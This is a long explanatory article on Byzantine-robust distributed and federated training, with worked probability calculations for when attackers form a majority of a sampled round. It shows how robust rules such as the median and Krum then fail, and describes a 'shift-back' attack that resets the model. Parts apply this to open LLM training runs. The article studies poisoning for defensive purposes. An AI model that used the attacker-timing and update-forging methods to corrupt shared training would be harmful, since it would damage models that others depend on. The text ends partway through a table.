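# Byzantine-robust distributed training when attackers form a majority of the clients sampled in one round

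## What is Byzantine-robust training, and why does the server sample clients?

Byzantine-robust training is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model across many computers when some of those computers may send wrong or malicious messages. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. In that problem, several generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. In machine learning, the generals are the computers that hold training data, and the plan is the next change to the model.

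A central server usually coordinates the training and combines the machines' contributions without being able to check them. Most of the theory assumes that every machine contributes at every step and that honest machines outnumber attackers. In practice, many servers use only a small sample of machines at a time, so attackers who are a minority overall can be a majority of that sample.

### One round of training

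A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, written as a vector x. A loss function f(x) measures how badly the model does on the data, and the gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves x a small step in the opposite direction.

In the distributed version, n machines called clients each hold part of the data. The server sends the current model to the clients. Client i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data and returns it. The server then averages what it has received and moves the model:

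x_new = x − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where γ is the step size. That is one round, and training may take thousands. Clients seldom go through all their data each time. They compute the gradient on a small random batch, which is right on average but carries a random error, or noise, whose variance the literature writes as σ².

Federated learning is the variant in which the data never leave the users' devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, together with an algorithm called federated averaging. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the model. Each of these clients takes many gradient steps on its own data and sends back the resulting model. The server then averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more training examples. If every client took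 just one step on all its data, this would be ordinary distributed gradient descent. The extra local steps reduce communication, and in their experiments they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

### What one attacker can do to an average

Suppose the model has a single parameter and there are five clients. Four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, so their mean is 1. The fifth is an attacker that wants the average of all five to be −10, so it sends −54, because (4 − 54)/5 = −10. It can produce any other average by sending five times the target minus the sum of the honest values. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that a single attacker can make any weighted sum of the inputs equal any vector, as long as the attacker's weight is not zero.

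That attacker had to know what the others were sending, and papers in this field usually assume that attackers do. Blanchard and colleagues let the attackers see the server's rule and every honest vector, and let them coordinate. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) likewise gives faulty machines complete knowledge of the system. This assumption is useful even if real attackers know less, because a guarantee against such an opponent also covers weaker ones, including a phone that sends garbage because its memory is failing. The server is honest in these models, and in most of them the same b clients are the attackers in every round.

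### Robust aggregation rules

The obvious remedy is to replace the average with something less easily dragged about. Four replacements turn up in nearly every paper.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where m is the number of attackers the server wants to withstand. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the input vectors. Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, returns whichever of the n input vectors has the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours.

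On the five numbers above, with m = 1, both medians and Krum return 1.0 and the trimmed mean returns about 0.93, so the −54 has almost no effect.

Krum compares each vector only with its near neighbours because, as Blanchard and colleagues found, the simpler rule of choosing the vector closest to all the others withstands one attacker but not two. One attacker can submit a distant vector that moves the centre of the whole group, and the other can submit a vector at that centre, which the rule then chooses. Krum needs n to exceed 2m + 2. The other rules can tolerate a fraction of attackers closer to one half, but none can tolerate one half itself.

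### The formal guarantee

What should such a rule promise? It cannot promise the exact honest mean, because the server does not know who is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, settled on a promise of closeness, and later papers on sampling use versions of it. Let a share of at most δ of the input vectors come from attackers, with δ below one half. Let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between two honest inputs, and write x̄ for the honest mean and x̂ for the output of the rule. The rule is robust, with constant c, if

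E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

With no attackers, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return the plain average. The right-hand side is also zero when all honest inputs are identical, in which case the server can return the value that the majority sent. Otherwise, the permitted error grows with the share of attackers and with how far apart the honest inputs are. This bound is the best possible apart from the constant. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that every rule has an error of at least δρ² on some inputs, and that the error has no upper limit once δ exceeds one half.

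Three of the four standard rules fail this test without modification; only the trimmed mean passes. With an odd number of honest clients, about half sending +1 and half −1, and no attackers, the mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum must return either +1 or −1. To fix the other three, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proposed shuffling the inputs, averaging them in small groups, and applying the rule to the group averages. Groups of two halve the variance between honest inputs, but they can also double the attackers' share, because one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average.

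A second definition uses a worst-case bound instead of a bound in expectation. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) required the squared error to stay within κ times the variance of the honest inputs around their mean, whichever n − m inputs are honest. They proved that κ must be at least m/(n − 2m). With 100 inputs, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 attackers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49, so the guarantee becomes much weaker well before attackers make up half the inputs.

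Researchers are still narrowing the gap between that limit and what actual rules achieve. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) tightened the bounds for Krum and gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring vectors, and practitioners tend to prefer it. For 100 inputs and 10 attackers, the paper's formulas place Krum's smallest possible κ between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 vectors.

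Both definitions count attackers among the vectors that the rule receives. Neither refers to clients who sent nothing.

### Why a robust rule is not enough

Training can still go wrong even if every client takes part and the rule meets its guarantee in every round, because the guarantee allows a small error each time. Honest gradients are noisy, so an attacker can send a vector that is slightly off in a chosen direction and looks like ordinary noise. One such vector does little harm, but the attackers' errors all point the same way, so they add up over many rounds instead of tending to cancel like the randomly directed errors of honest clients.

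Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) demonstrated this against the defences of the day in *A Little Is Enough*. Corrupting 20% of the clients cut an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, by half or more under some defences. Plain averaging held up better than any of the robust rules because the honest majority diluted the bias, but a cruder attack destroys averaging at once.

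In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues then proved that this weakness is shared by every method that ignores which client sent each vector and keeps no record of earlier rounds. On some problems, any such method is left with an error of order δσ²/μ however long it runs, even when the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point (μ measures how steeply the bowl curves). To avoid this error, the server has to use history, and the same clients must be the attackers throughout training. If different clients could turn malicious in each round, the same bound would apply to every method.

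Their remedy is momentum. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that in place of the newest one:

new momentum = β · old momentum + (1 − β) · newest gradient

With β at 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and much of their random error cancels. Honest clients then send vectors that lie closer together, which lowers ρ² and limits how much bias attackers can add without being detected. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that when all clients draw their data from the same source, the average squared gradient falls roughly as √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T) over T rounds, so attackers slow training but no longer prevent it from converging.

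Momentum is one of several ways to reduce variance. In another family of methods, clients send gradient differences most of the time. A client computes the gradient at the new model and at the previous one, on the same batch of data, and sends the difference. When the two models are close, the two gradients are too, so the difference is small and carries little noise. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea, with an occasional round of full gradients so that errors do not accumulate.

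### When honest clients hold different data

Neither technique removes differences that come from the data themselves. If one phone's owner writes in a regional dialect and another's photographs only birds, the two phones' gradients will differ however many batches each client averages over. The usual measure of this heterogeneity is ζ², an upper bound on the mean squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the average of all honest clients' true gradients.

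The server cannot distinguish an honest client with unusual data from an attacker posing as one. If it discards the unusual vector, it may lose the only examples of something the model ought to learn, but if it keeps the vector, it may be accepting an attacker's input. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, because of this ambiguity, for any algorithm there are problems on which the squared gradient at the final model stays at least of order δζ², no matter how many rounds are run.

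The bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for robust gradient descent, with exact gradients and step size 1/L, makes this error floor easy to see. After T rounds the squared gradient at the chosen model is at most

4κζ² + 4L(f(x₀) − f*)/T

where L limits how fast the gradient can change, x₀ is the starting model and f* the lowest possible loss. The second term fades as T grows. The first does not depend on T.

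Heterogeneity can also lower the number of attackers that any method could tolerate. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser measure of heterogeneity, which allows disagreement among honest clients to grow with the size of the overall gradient, by a factor B². Under that measure, the attackers' share must stay below 1/(2 + B²). With B = 1, no method can tolerate attackers making up a third or more of the clients.

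The practical effect can be large. The bucketing paper tests an attack in which the attackers copy one honest client, so that client's data is counted several times and nothing the attackers send looks false. The test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 25 clients, 5 of them attackers. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Centered clipping, in the last row, starts from a guess at the mean, caps the length of each vector's deviation from that guess, and adds the average of the capped deviations to the guess.

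| Rule | Clients hold similar data | Clients hold different data | Different data, averaged in pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

In theory, training can avoid the error floor if a single model can fit every honest client's data at once, as very large networks often can. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero near the end of training, and an attacker's vector stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence to the optimum in that case, provided the disagreement among honest clients is mild relative to the attackers' share.

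### Why the server hears from only some clients

The discussion so far has assumed that every client takes part in every round, which is realistic for some federations. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani et al., 2025) describes a method designed for full participation by a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals or banks.

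When the clients are phones, the server can't include all of them in every round. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and expected each phone to take part in only a few rounds a day, while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. They also found that adding clients to a round brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point, so there was little reason to wait for all of them.

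*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reported that Google's production system had about 10 million daily active devices, of which up to 10,000 took part at the same time. For most models, updates from a few hundred devices per round were enough. Between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out, so the server typically selected 130% of the target number.

The server also can't freely choose which clients take part in a round. *FedScale* (2021), a benchmark for federated learning, used a week of activity records from 136,000 users, in which the number of available devices varied with the time of day and each device was available only for short periods. McMahan and colleagues had noted earlier that phones whose owners speak American English are probably plugged in at different hours from those whose owners speak British English, so the clients available at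 a given moment may not represent all clients. Most analyses of sampling ignore this and assume that the server draws its s clients at random.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) describes the natural way to combine robust aggregation with client sampling, in which the sampled clients send their momentum and the server applies a robust rule to the s vectors it receives. The rule's guarantee requires that attackers sent fewer than half of those s vectors, while the assumption about the population is that b is less than half of n. These conditions are the same when s equals n, but when the server samples fewer clients, whether at random or not, the assumption may not be enough for the guarantee to hold.

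Deepesh Data and Suhas Diggavi combined Byzantine robustness with client sampling in a 2021 analysis, but Malinovsky and colleagues note that it requires at least three times as many participants in each round as there are attackers in total. If 1% of Google's 10 million devices were malicious, each round would need 300,000 participants, when a few hundred would be enough for training. In a sample of a few hundred or fewer, the share of attackers depends on chance, and no assumption about the population as a whole keeps it below one half in every round.

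## How often do attackers form a majority of a sampled round?

Malinovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 clients, 5 of them attackers, in which the server drew 4 clients at random each round. The attackers followed the rules until they held a majority of the sample. The average sample contains one attacker, but the attackers do not have to wait long for a majority.

### The chance in one round

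The server can choose 4 clients out of 20 in 4,845 ways, all equally likely. Exactly three attackers appear in 150 of these samples, because there are 10 ways to choose 3 of the 5 attackers and 15 ways to choose 1 of the 15 honest clients. Another 5 samples consist entirely of attackers. Attackers therefore have a majority in 155 of the 4,845 samples, or 3.2%.

The same counting works for any system. If A is the number of attackers in the sample, then

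P(A = k) = C(b, k) · C(n − b, s − k) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The chance q of an attacker-majority round is the sum of these terms over every k greater than s/2.

In another common model the sample size is not fixed. Each client joins a round independently with probability r, as if every phone tossed a biased coin. The number of attackers A and the number of honest clients H then vary separately:

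q = P(A > H), where A ~ Binomial(b, r) and H ~ Binomial(n − b, r)

With r = 0.2, the 20 clients above still produce samples of 4 on average, but q rises from 3.2% to 7.3% because the sample size now varies and attackers can more easily form a majority in small samples. In 2.4% of rounds, the sample contains at least one attacker and no honest clients.

When the population is very large compared with the sample, each of the s sampled clients is an attacker with probability b/n, almost independently of the others, and the binomial distribution is accurate enough. In a small population, the binomial overestimates the chance of an attacker majority, because each attacker the server draws leaves one fewer to draw. For a sample of 4 clients out of 20, it gives 5.1%, while the correct figure is 3.2%.

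### The chance over a whole training run

If the server draws a fresh sample every round, the chance that all T rounds escape an attacker majority is (1 − q)^T. The chance of at least one attacker-majority round is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^T

With q at 3.2%, this passes one half after 22 rounds and reaches about 96% after 100.

*Tackling Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the extreme case, a server that samples one client per round. Any attacker the server samples is then the only client in that round. If b of the n clients are attackers, the probability that the server samples no attackers in T rounds is (1 − b/n)^T. With 1% of clients as attackers, that probability is 0.7% after 500 rounds.

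The table gives the chance that attackers form a majority in at least one of 500 rounds, when the client population is much larger than the sample. An entry of ~0 means a chance of less than one in a million.

| Attackers among all clients | 5 sampled | 10 sampled | 30 sampled | 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| 10% | 98.6% | 7.1% | 0.0002% | ~0 |
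| 20% | >99.9% | 95.9% | 2.6% | ~0 |
| 30% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 95.9% | 0.45% |

Most of the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. With 20% attackers, at least one attacker-majority round is almost certain in samples of 10 and practically impossible in samples of 100. Small probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so a longer run slightly raises the sample size needed to make a majority round unlikely. Over 5,000 rounds, the 2.6% for samples of 30 rises to 23%.

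An experiment by Allouah and colleagues allows a rough check. They trained an image classifier on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them attackers. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. By the hypergeometric formula, the chance of at least one attacker-majority round in 500 rounds is about 90% for samples of 10, 9% for samples of 20 and 0.2% for samples of 30. Training thus seems to have failed even at sample sizes where an attacker majority was unlikely, which is not surprising, because attackers often need less than a majority to disrupt training.

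### When less than a majority is enough

Each aggregation rule tolerates up to m attackers in a round, and its guarantee no longer holds with m + 1, even if they are a minority. Allouah and colleagues therefore count a training run as safe only if every round contains at most m attackers. The probability that a round exceeds this tolerance is the sum starting at k = m + 1 instead of just above s/2.

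Ties are the simplest example. The median of four numbers is halfway between the two middle ones. If two of the four clients are attackers and both send enormous values, one of the middle numbers is theirs, and they can move the median as far as they like. Two or more attackers appear in 1,205 of the 4,845 samples, or 24.9%. At that rate, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is 94%.

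Bucketing, which first averages the updates in pairs, makes a sample of four even more vulnerable. It turns four updates into two, so a single attacker corrupts one of the two, and 72% of the samples contain at least one attacker.

Krum needs more than 2m + 2 inputs to tolerate m attackers, so with 10 sampled clients it tolerates at most 3. If attackers are 10% of a large population, the chance that at least one of 500 rounds samples six or more of them is 7.1%, as in the table. For five or more the chance is 56%, and for four or more, which is already too many for Krum, it is 99.8%.

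A server can also cause this problem by setting m low to discard fewer honest values. Suppose a trimmed mean over 30 updates uses m = 6. With 10% attackers in the population, more than six are sampled in 2.6% of rounds, or about 13 in 500. The table's 0.0002% for an outright majority would greatly understate that server's risk.

The plain average tolerates no attackers, so the relevant probability is that of drawing at least one, 1 − (1 − b/n)^s, which rises with the sample size. If 0.1% of clients are attackers, a sample of 5 contains at least one in 0.5% of rounds and a sample of 100 in 9.5%. This case matters in practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, listed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities, only three of which offered a robust rule such as Krum.

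### Why large deployments look safe

The best-known real systems, which train on phones, probably do not fall in the dangerous part of the table. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google Research, compared the assumptions of attack papers with its own estimates of what is plausible in production. The attack papers typically assumed 50 to 100 clients, of which the attacker controlled 20% to 50%. Production systems that train on users' devices have between a thousand and ten billion clients, and a round can include up to 5,000.

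They put the plausible attacker share far lower than the papers did. Someone who only feeds false data to an app might reach 0.1% of clients. Someone who breaks into the devices, and can therefore send any update, might reach 0.01%. At either share, an attacker majority is too rare to worry about, even in a sample of five clients.

Their main argument is that controlling a large share of clients would be expensive. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. Devices cost about $25 each, before any modification to send false updates, so 0.01% of the keyboard's users would cost $2.5 million and 10% would cost $2.5 billion. An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one through a popular app. They would then have to hide it from anti-malware services and keep it working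 as the target app was updated. Someone with that much access could steal login details or commit advertising fraud instead. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an insider able to compromise a double-digit percentage of clients could probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against a compromised server.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that sample size had no noticeable effect on attacks against robust rules, but they tested this with 1% attackers, a share at which even samples of ten practically never contain an attacker majority. The finding therefore does not carry over to a share of 20%. They explained it by noting that the expected share of attackers is the same in samples of any size, but the chance of a majority depends on how far individual samples stray from that average, and small samples stray much further.

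In federations of banks or hospitals, sampling cannot turn an attacker minority into a majority. These federations have at most about a hundred members, and all of them take part in every round, so the attackers' share of each round equals their share of the federation.

Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to papers that place a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that if 10 of 100 clients are sampled at random, an attacker must control 71 clients to get at least four of the ten places each round with 99% probability.

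An attacker who needs only one good round can get by with far fewer clients than steady control requires. In the same system, 7 attackers have a 55% chance of holding four or more places at least once in 500 rounds. With 17 attackers, the chance of an outright majority at least once is 51%. Random selection makes attackers weak on average, as Chen and colleagues argue, but in a system this small they will still occasionally be strong in a round.

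### Small cohorts and fake clients

The case for large deployments depends on the operator keeping fake accounts out, which Shejwalkar and colleagues state as an assumption. They think a provider that lets someone run millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning.

Some operators lack Google's identity checks. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found two different assumptions in the attack literature. Some papers assume that the attacker takes over a few genuine devices, usually less than 1% of all clients. Others assume that the attacker adds fake clients, often more than 10%, which is much easier because one computer can emulate many phones. They accept that Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri are well protected against fake clients, but consider the attack realistic for applications built on less secure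 third-party software, for models trained on the users of a social network with many fake accounts, and for household devices such as cameras and routers.

The price comparison assumes that an attacker can rent hijacked devices for $1 each and that 1 in 100 of them runs the target application. To take over 100 genuine clients, the attacker must rent 10,000 devices for $10,000. Fake clients can run on any device. In a system of 1,000 genuine clients, adding 112 fake ones costs $112 and makes them 10% of the total, while adding 251 costs $251 and makes them 20%.

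Mozaffari and colleagues sampled 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds. With those settings, the hypergeometric formula gives an attacker who spends $112 a 0.02% chance of forming a majority in at least one round, and an attacker who spends $251 a 48% chance. An attacker who spends about $430 to control 30% of the clients is practically certain to get a majority in at least one round.

The number of fake clients needed for a given share grows in proportion to the number of genuine users. With a million genuine users, a 20% share takes 250,000 fake clients, and so many new accounts might attract attention. The exposed systems are therefore those that combine few users, small samples and weak identity checks.

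Fake clients are handicapped because they hold no real data from which to construct a plausible false update. In experiments that Mozaffari and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 with the coordinate-wise median, a 20% share of fake clients reduced accuracy to 33%. When the attacker also took over one genuine client and used its images to generate training data for 249 fake ones, accuracy fell to 13%, at almost the same cost. Lacking real data matters less when attackers form a majority of the round, because they no longer need to pass for honest clients.

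Attack papers still assume large shares of malicious clients, but many use samples so large that attackers almost never form a majority of a round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) adds 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones and samples 10% of clients per round, or 144. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients, 1% to 30% of them malicious, and samples 100 per round. Even at 30%, the chance that attackers form a majority in at least one of 500 rounds is only 0.45%. In both papers, the attacks defeated existing defences even though attackers were almost always a minority of the round, so sampling enough clients to prevent attacker majorities does not protect against these attacks.

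### Language models trained in the open

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models over the internet with help from strangers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with contributors who needed no registration or approval. A scoring system called Gauntlet paid them in tokens according to how useful their updates were. Such projects have few participants and no identity checks, so they seem to belong in the worst part of the table.

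The largest of these runs shows why the table cannot be applied directly. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model with at least 70 contributors over the whole run. On average, 24.4 contributors were active at a time, and 16.9 had their updates included in a round, where the limit was 20.

Suppose the server had drawn 17 of 24 active contributors at random. A majority of 17 is nine, so eight attackers, a third of the active contributors, could never have formed a majority. Nine attackers would have formed one in 1.9% of rounds. A sample that includes most of the population cannot differ much from it, even when both are small.

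Gauntlet's validator, a program that tests updates on small batches of data, ranked the contributors and chose the best rather than selecting at random. This can exclude all attackers if their updates score badly. But attackers can earn selection by doing useful work for a while, and whether they form a majority then depends more on their number among the active contributors than on luck. Lidin and colleagues also scaled each update relative to the median length so that no single contributor could dominate with an oversized one, but a majority of attackers would determine that median.

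An identity in this network may be cheap, but the project expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. The validator also checked whether an update improved the model on that contributor's own assigned data, partly to catch participants who copied others. These measures make it harder for one machine to pose as ten contributors, although a wealthy attacker could still rent ten machines.

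*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a differently organised training run, in which no machine held the whole model. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The system divided the model into seven consecutive stages, and machines averaged their parameters only with others working on the same stage.

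Splitting the machines into stages has much the same effect as sampling, because an attacker needs a majority in only one stage. If 14 of 70 machines are attackers and the system randomly assigns ten machines to each stage, there is about a 2% chance that attackers outnumber honest machines in at least one stage. The system makes a new draw only when machines join or leave, but contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. An attacker who could choose the stage would need only 6 of the 70 machines for a majority.

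Agora also weights each machine's contribution by the number of training examples it has processed. A few fast machines can therefore outweigh many slow ones, so the attackers' share of the weight matters more than their share of the machines. The contributions are combined by weighted average, which formally tolerates no attackers, whether or not they form a majority. The project relied mainly on admission control. A gatekeeper program checked each newcomer's software and assigned the newcomer to a stage that needed help. A newcomer whose copy of the model was out of date contributed nothing to the average for its first 500 steps. As long as the software check works, it keeps attackers out. If someone gets around it, sending newcomers to the weakest stage could put several of that person's machines in the same small group.

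### When selection is not uniform

All the formulas so far assume that every client is equally likely to be selected. Malinovsky and colleagues leave other selection patterns to future work, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that dropouts affect honest and malicious clients equally. Neither assumption is safe when honest clients are phones that are only sometimes available, because an attacker's machines can be available all day.

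If each attacker is w times as likely to be available as an honest client, the attackers' share of the clients that the server can choose from is

w·b / (w·b + n − b)

This effective share replaces b/n in the calculation. Suppose honest phones are available a tenth of the time and attackers are always available, so that w = 10. Attackers who make up 1% of registered clients then make up 9.2% of available clients. With 5 clients sampled per round, their chance of forming a majority in at least one of 500 rounds rises from 0.5% to 96.5%.

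Once attackers exceed 1/(1 + w) of all clients (9.1% in this example), they outnumber the honest clients available at a typical moment. Larger samples then make an attacker majority more likely, because they reflect the available clients more closely and most of those are attackers.

The attackers' share of available clients also changes with the time of day. Suppose 5% of all clients are attackers who never disconnect, and the proportion of honest phones available falls from 20% in the evening to 5% around midday. The attackers' share then rises from 21% to 51%. A daily average would hide this rise, and attackers can wait to send false updates until few honest phones are available.

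Attackers can also increase their share of a round by replying faster than honest clients. Suppose a server that needs 100 clients asks 130, the same margin as in Google's system, and keeps the first 100 replies. Suppose also that attackers always reply first, since they can skip training. If 30% of the population are attackers, then in about 1.5% of rounds the 130 include at least 51 attackers, who fill a majority of the 100 places. If the server simply used 100 clients chosen at random, attackers would form a majority in 0.0009% of rounds. Over 500 rounds, the chance of at least one attacker majority is 0.45% with the 100 random clients and more than 99.9% when the server asks 130 and attackers reply first.

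Deadlines can also hinder attackers. Chen and colleagues point out that many published attacks build the false update from the honest ones, so the attacker must wait for the slowest honest client and may miss the deadline. More elaborate attacks also take extra computing time. An attacker who holds a majority of the round can avoid both delays, since even a crude update prepared in advance may be enough.

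## Why do robust aggregation rules fail in such a round?

Robust aggregation rules use no direct evidence of which clients are honest. They return a vector close to most of the input vectors, which works as long as most of those come from honest clients. When attackers form the majority and submit similar vectors, the same procedure returns what the attackers want. A cleverer rule would not help, because the vectors from a single round do not contain enough information to tell the two groups apart.

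### Two situations with the same input

Suppose the model has one parameter and the server samples five clients, who send +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1. If the two clients who sent +1 are attackers and the other three are honest, the server should return −1. If the two who sent +1 are honest and the other three are attackers who agreed to send −1, the server should return +1.

The five numbers are the same whether there are two attackers or three, so any rule that uses only those numbers gives the same output in both cases. With two attackers, the rule's guarantee applies and requires an output of exactly −1, because the three honest inputs are identical. The rule must then also return −1 with three attackers, where its error is 2. If the groups had sent plus and minus one million, the error would be two million, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues found no upper limit on the error once attackers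 exceed half of the clients. Adding randomness to the rule does not help, because the output would still have the same probability distribution in both cases.

A rule that is guaranteed to work against two attackers out of five clients must therefore produce the result the attackers choose when there are three. In real training, the attackers would also have to imitate the noise in honest gradients, which they can do by computing gradients on false data, such as photographs with the wrong labels.

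Robust aggregation also fails when exactly half of the sampled clients are attackers. If two clients are at +1 and two at −1, returning 0 is wrong by 1 whichever pair is honest. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) uses these two groups to prove that no method can guarantee learning if half or more of the participants may be attackers, because no number is within 0.5 of both −1 and +1.

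Knowing how many of all the clients are attackers does not help the server in such a round. Suppose 5 of 20 clients are attackers and the server samples five clients at random. The sample contains two attackers 29% of the time and three attackers 6.8% of the time. If each group always votes together and the server sees a split of three against two, the three are honest in about 81% of cases. The server's best choice is therefore to trust the majority, which fails whenever the attackers are the majority.

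### What a remedy has to add

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that even when half or more of the data is false, in many problems an algorithm can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct. In the example above, the list would be +1 and −1. A server has to move the model in one direction, so it must choose one answer from the list. The paper suggests choosing with a small set of verified data, whose required size grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

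Verified data helps only if it resembles the honest clients' data. For example, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes a server that scores every update with its own loss function and uses only the best. The method needs just one honest client per round, but the server's loss must closely approximate the clients' true loss.

A larger sample makes attacker majorities so rare that the server can ignore them, provided that the attackers' share of the population has a known limit and the attackers cannot influence which clients are sampled.

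A server can restore an honest majority by adding stored vectors from absent clients to the five it has just received. This works only if the server can recognise clients from one round to the next, the same clients stay honest, and the old vectors are still roughly right for the current model.

With a limit on how far the model can move in each round, attackers who control a round can move it only a short distance, although the limit does not identify the honest group. This works if honest updates seldom need to exceed the limit and enough rounds have an honest majority to repair the damage.

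### Five inputs, three of them from attackers

The standard rules fail in slightly different ways. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers send −50. Then suppose a third attacker replaces the client that sent 1.0 and also sends −50. The table gives the output of each rule.

| Rule | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −19.4 | −29.6 |
| Median | 0.9 | −50 |
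| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | −16.0 | −33.0 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 2 | 0.9 | −50 |
| Krum, m = 1 | 1.0 | −50 |

The median of five numbers is the third in order of size. If three of the five clients are attackers and all send the same number, that number is the median, whether it is −50 or −50 million.

The trimmed mean with m = 1 drops one −50 and the 1.1, then averages −50, −50 and 0.9. The remaining honest value raises the average slightly, but the attackers can compensate by each sending (3t − 0.9)/2 to get any output t below 0.9. This rule had already failed with two attackers, because it was set to withstand only one. With m = 2, it keeps only the middle value and becomes the median.

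Krum with m = 1 scores each number by its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The three attackers all send −50, so each has two neighbours at distance 0 and scores 0, the lowest possible. The honest client at 0.9 has its nearest neighbours at 1.1 and −50, so it scores about 2,591. Krum therefore returns the attackers' number, whatever value they choose. When there were only two attackers, each had one neighbour at distance 0 and the next 50.9 away, so Krum chose an honest value.

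With three attackers, all four robust rules in the table do worse than the plain average, because they discard the honest values or let the attackers' values override them, while the average still includes them.

Centered clipping is an exception because it limits how far attackers can move the output. Suppose it starts from a guess of 1.0 and caps each deviation at 0.5. The three attackers each contribute a deviation of −0.5, the two honest deviations cancel, and the output is 1.0 − 1.5/5 = 0.7, whether the attackers sent −50 or −50 million. The attackers still choose the direction, and they can move the output further each time the server repeats the calculation within a round.

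### How one round undoes thousands

Everything the model has learned is in its current parameters. If u₁ to u_T are the aggregated vectors of the first T rounds, those parameters are

x = x₀ − γ · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)

Each honest round adds a modest amount to the sum. If attackers can set even one round's term to any value, they can cancel all the others.

Malinovsky and colleagues built an attack on this fact and named it shift-back. The attackers follow the rules whenever they are not a majority of the sample. When they are, each of them sends x₀ − x, the displacement from the current model to the starting point. That vector brings the model back exactly if the server adds what it receives. A server that subtracts γ times the aggregated vector, as in gradient descent, needs the vector (x − x₀)/γ, since

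x − γ · (x − x₀)/γ = x₀

In one example, the loss is f(x) = x²/2, which has its minimum at 0 and gradient x. Training starts at x₀ = 10 with step size γ = 0.1, and the honest clients compute exact gradients, so each honest round multiplies x by 0.9. The server aggregates the clients' gradients by taking their median. In round 51, three of the five sampled clients are attackers.

| Round | Majority | Aggregated vector | x after the round | Loss |
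|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | Honest | 10 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 2 | Honest | 9 | 8.1 | 32.8 |
| 10 | Honest | 3.87 | 3.49 | 6.1 |
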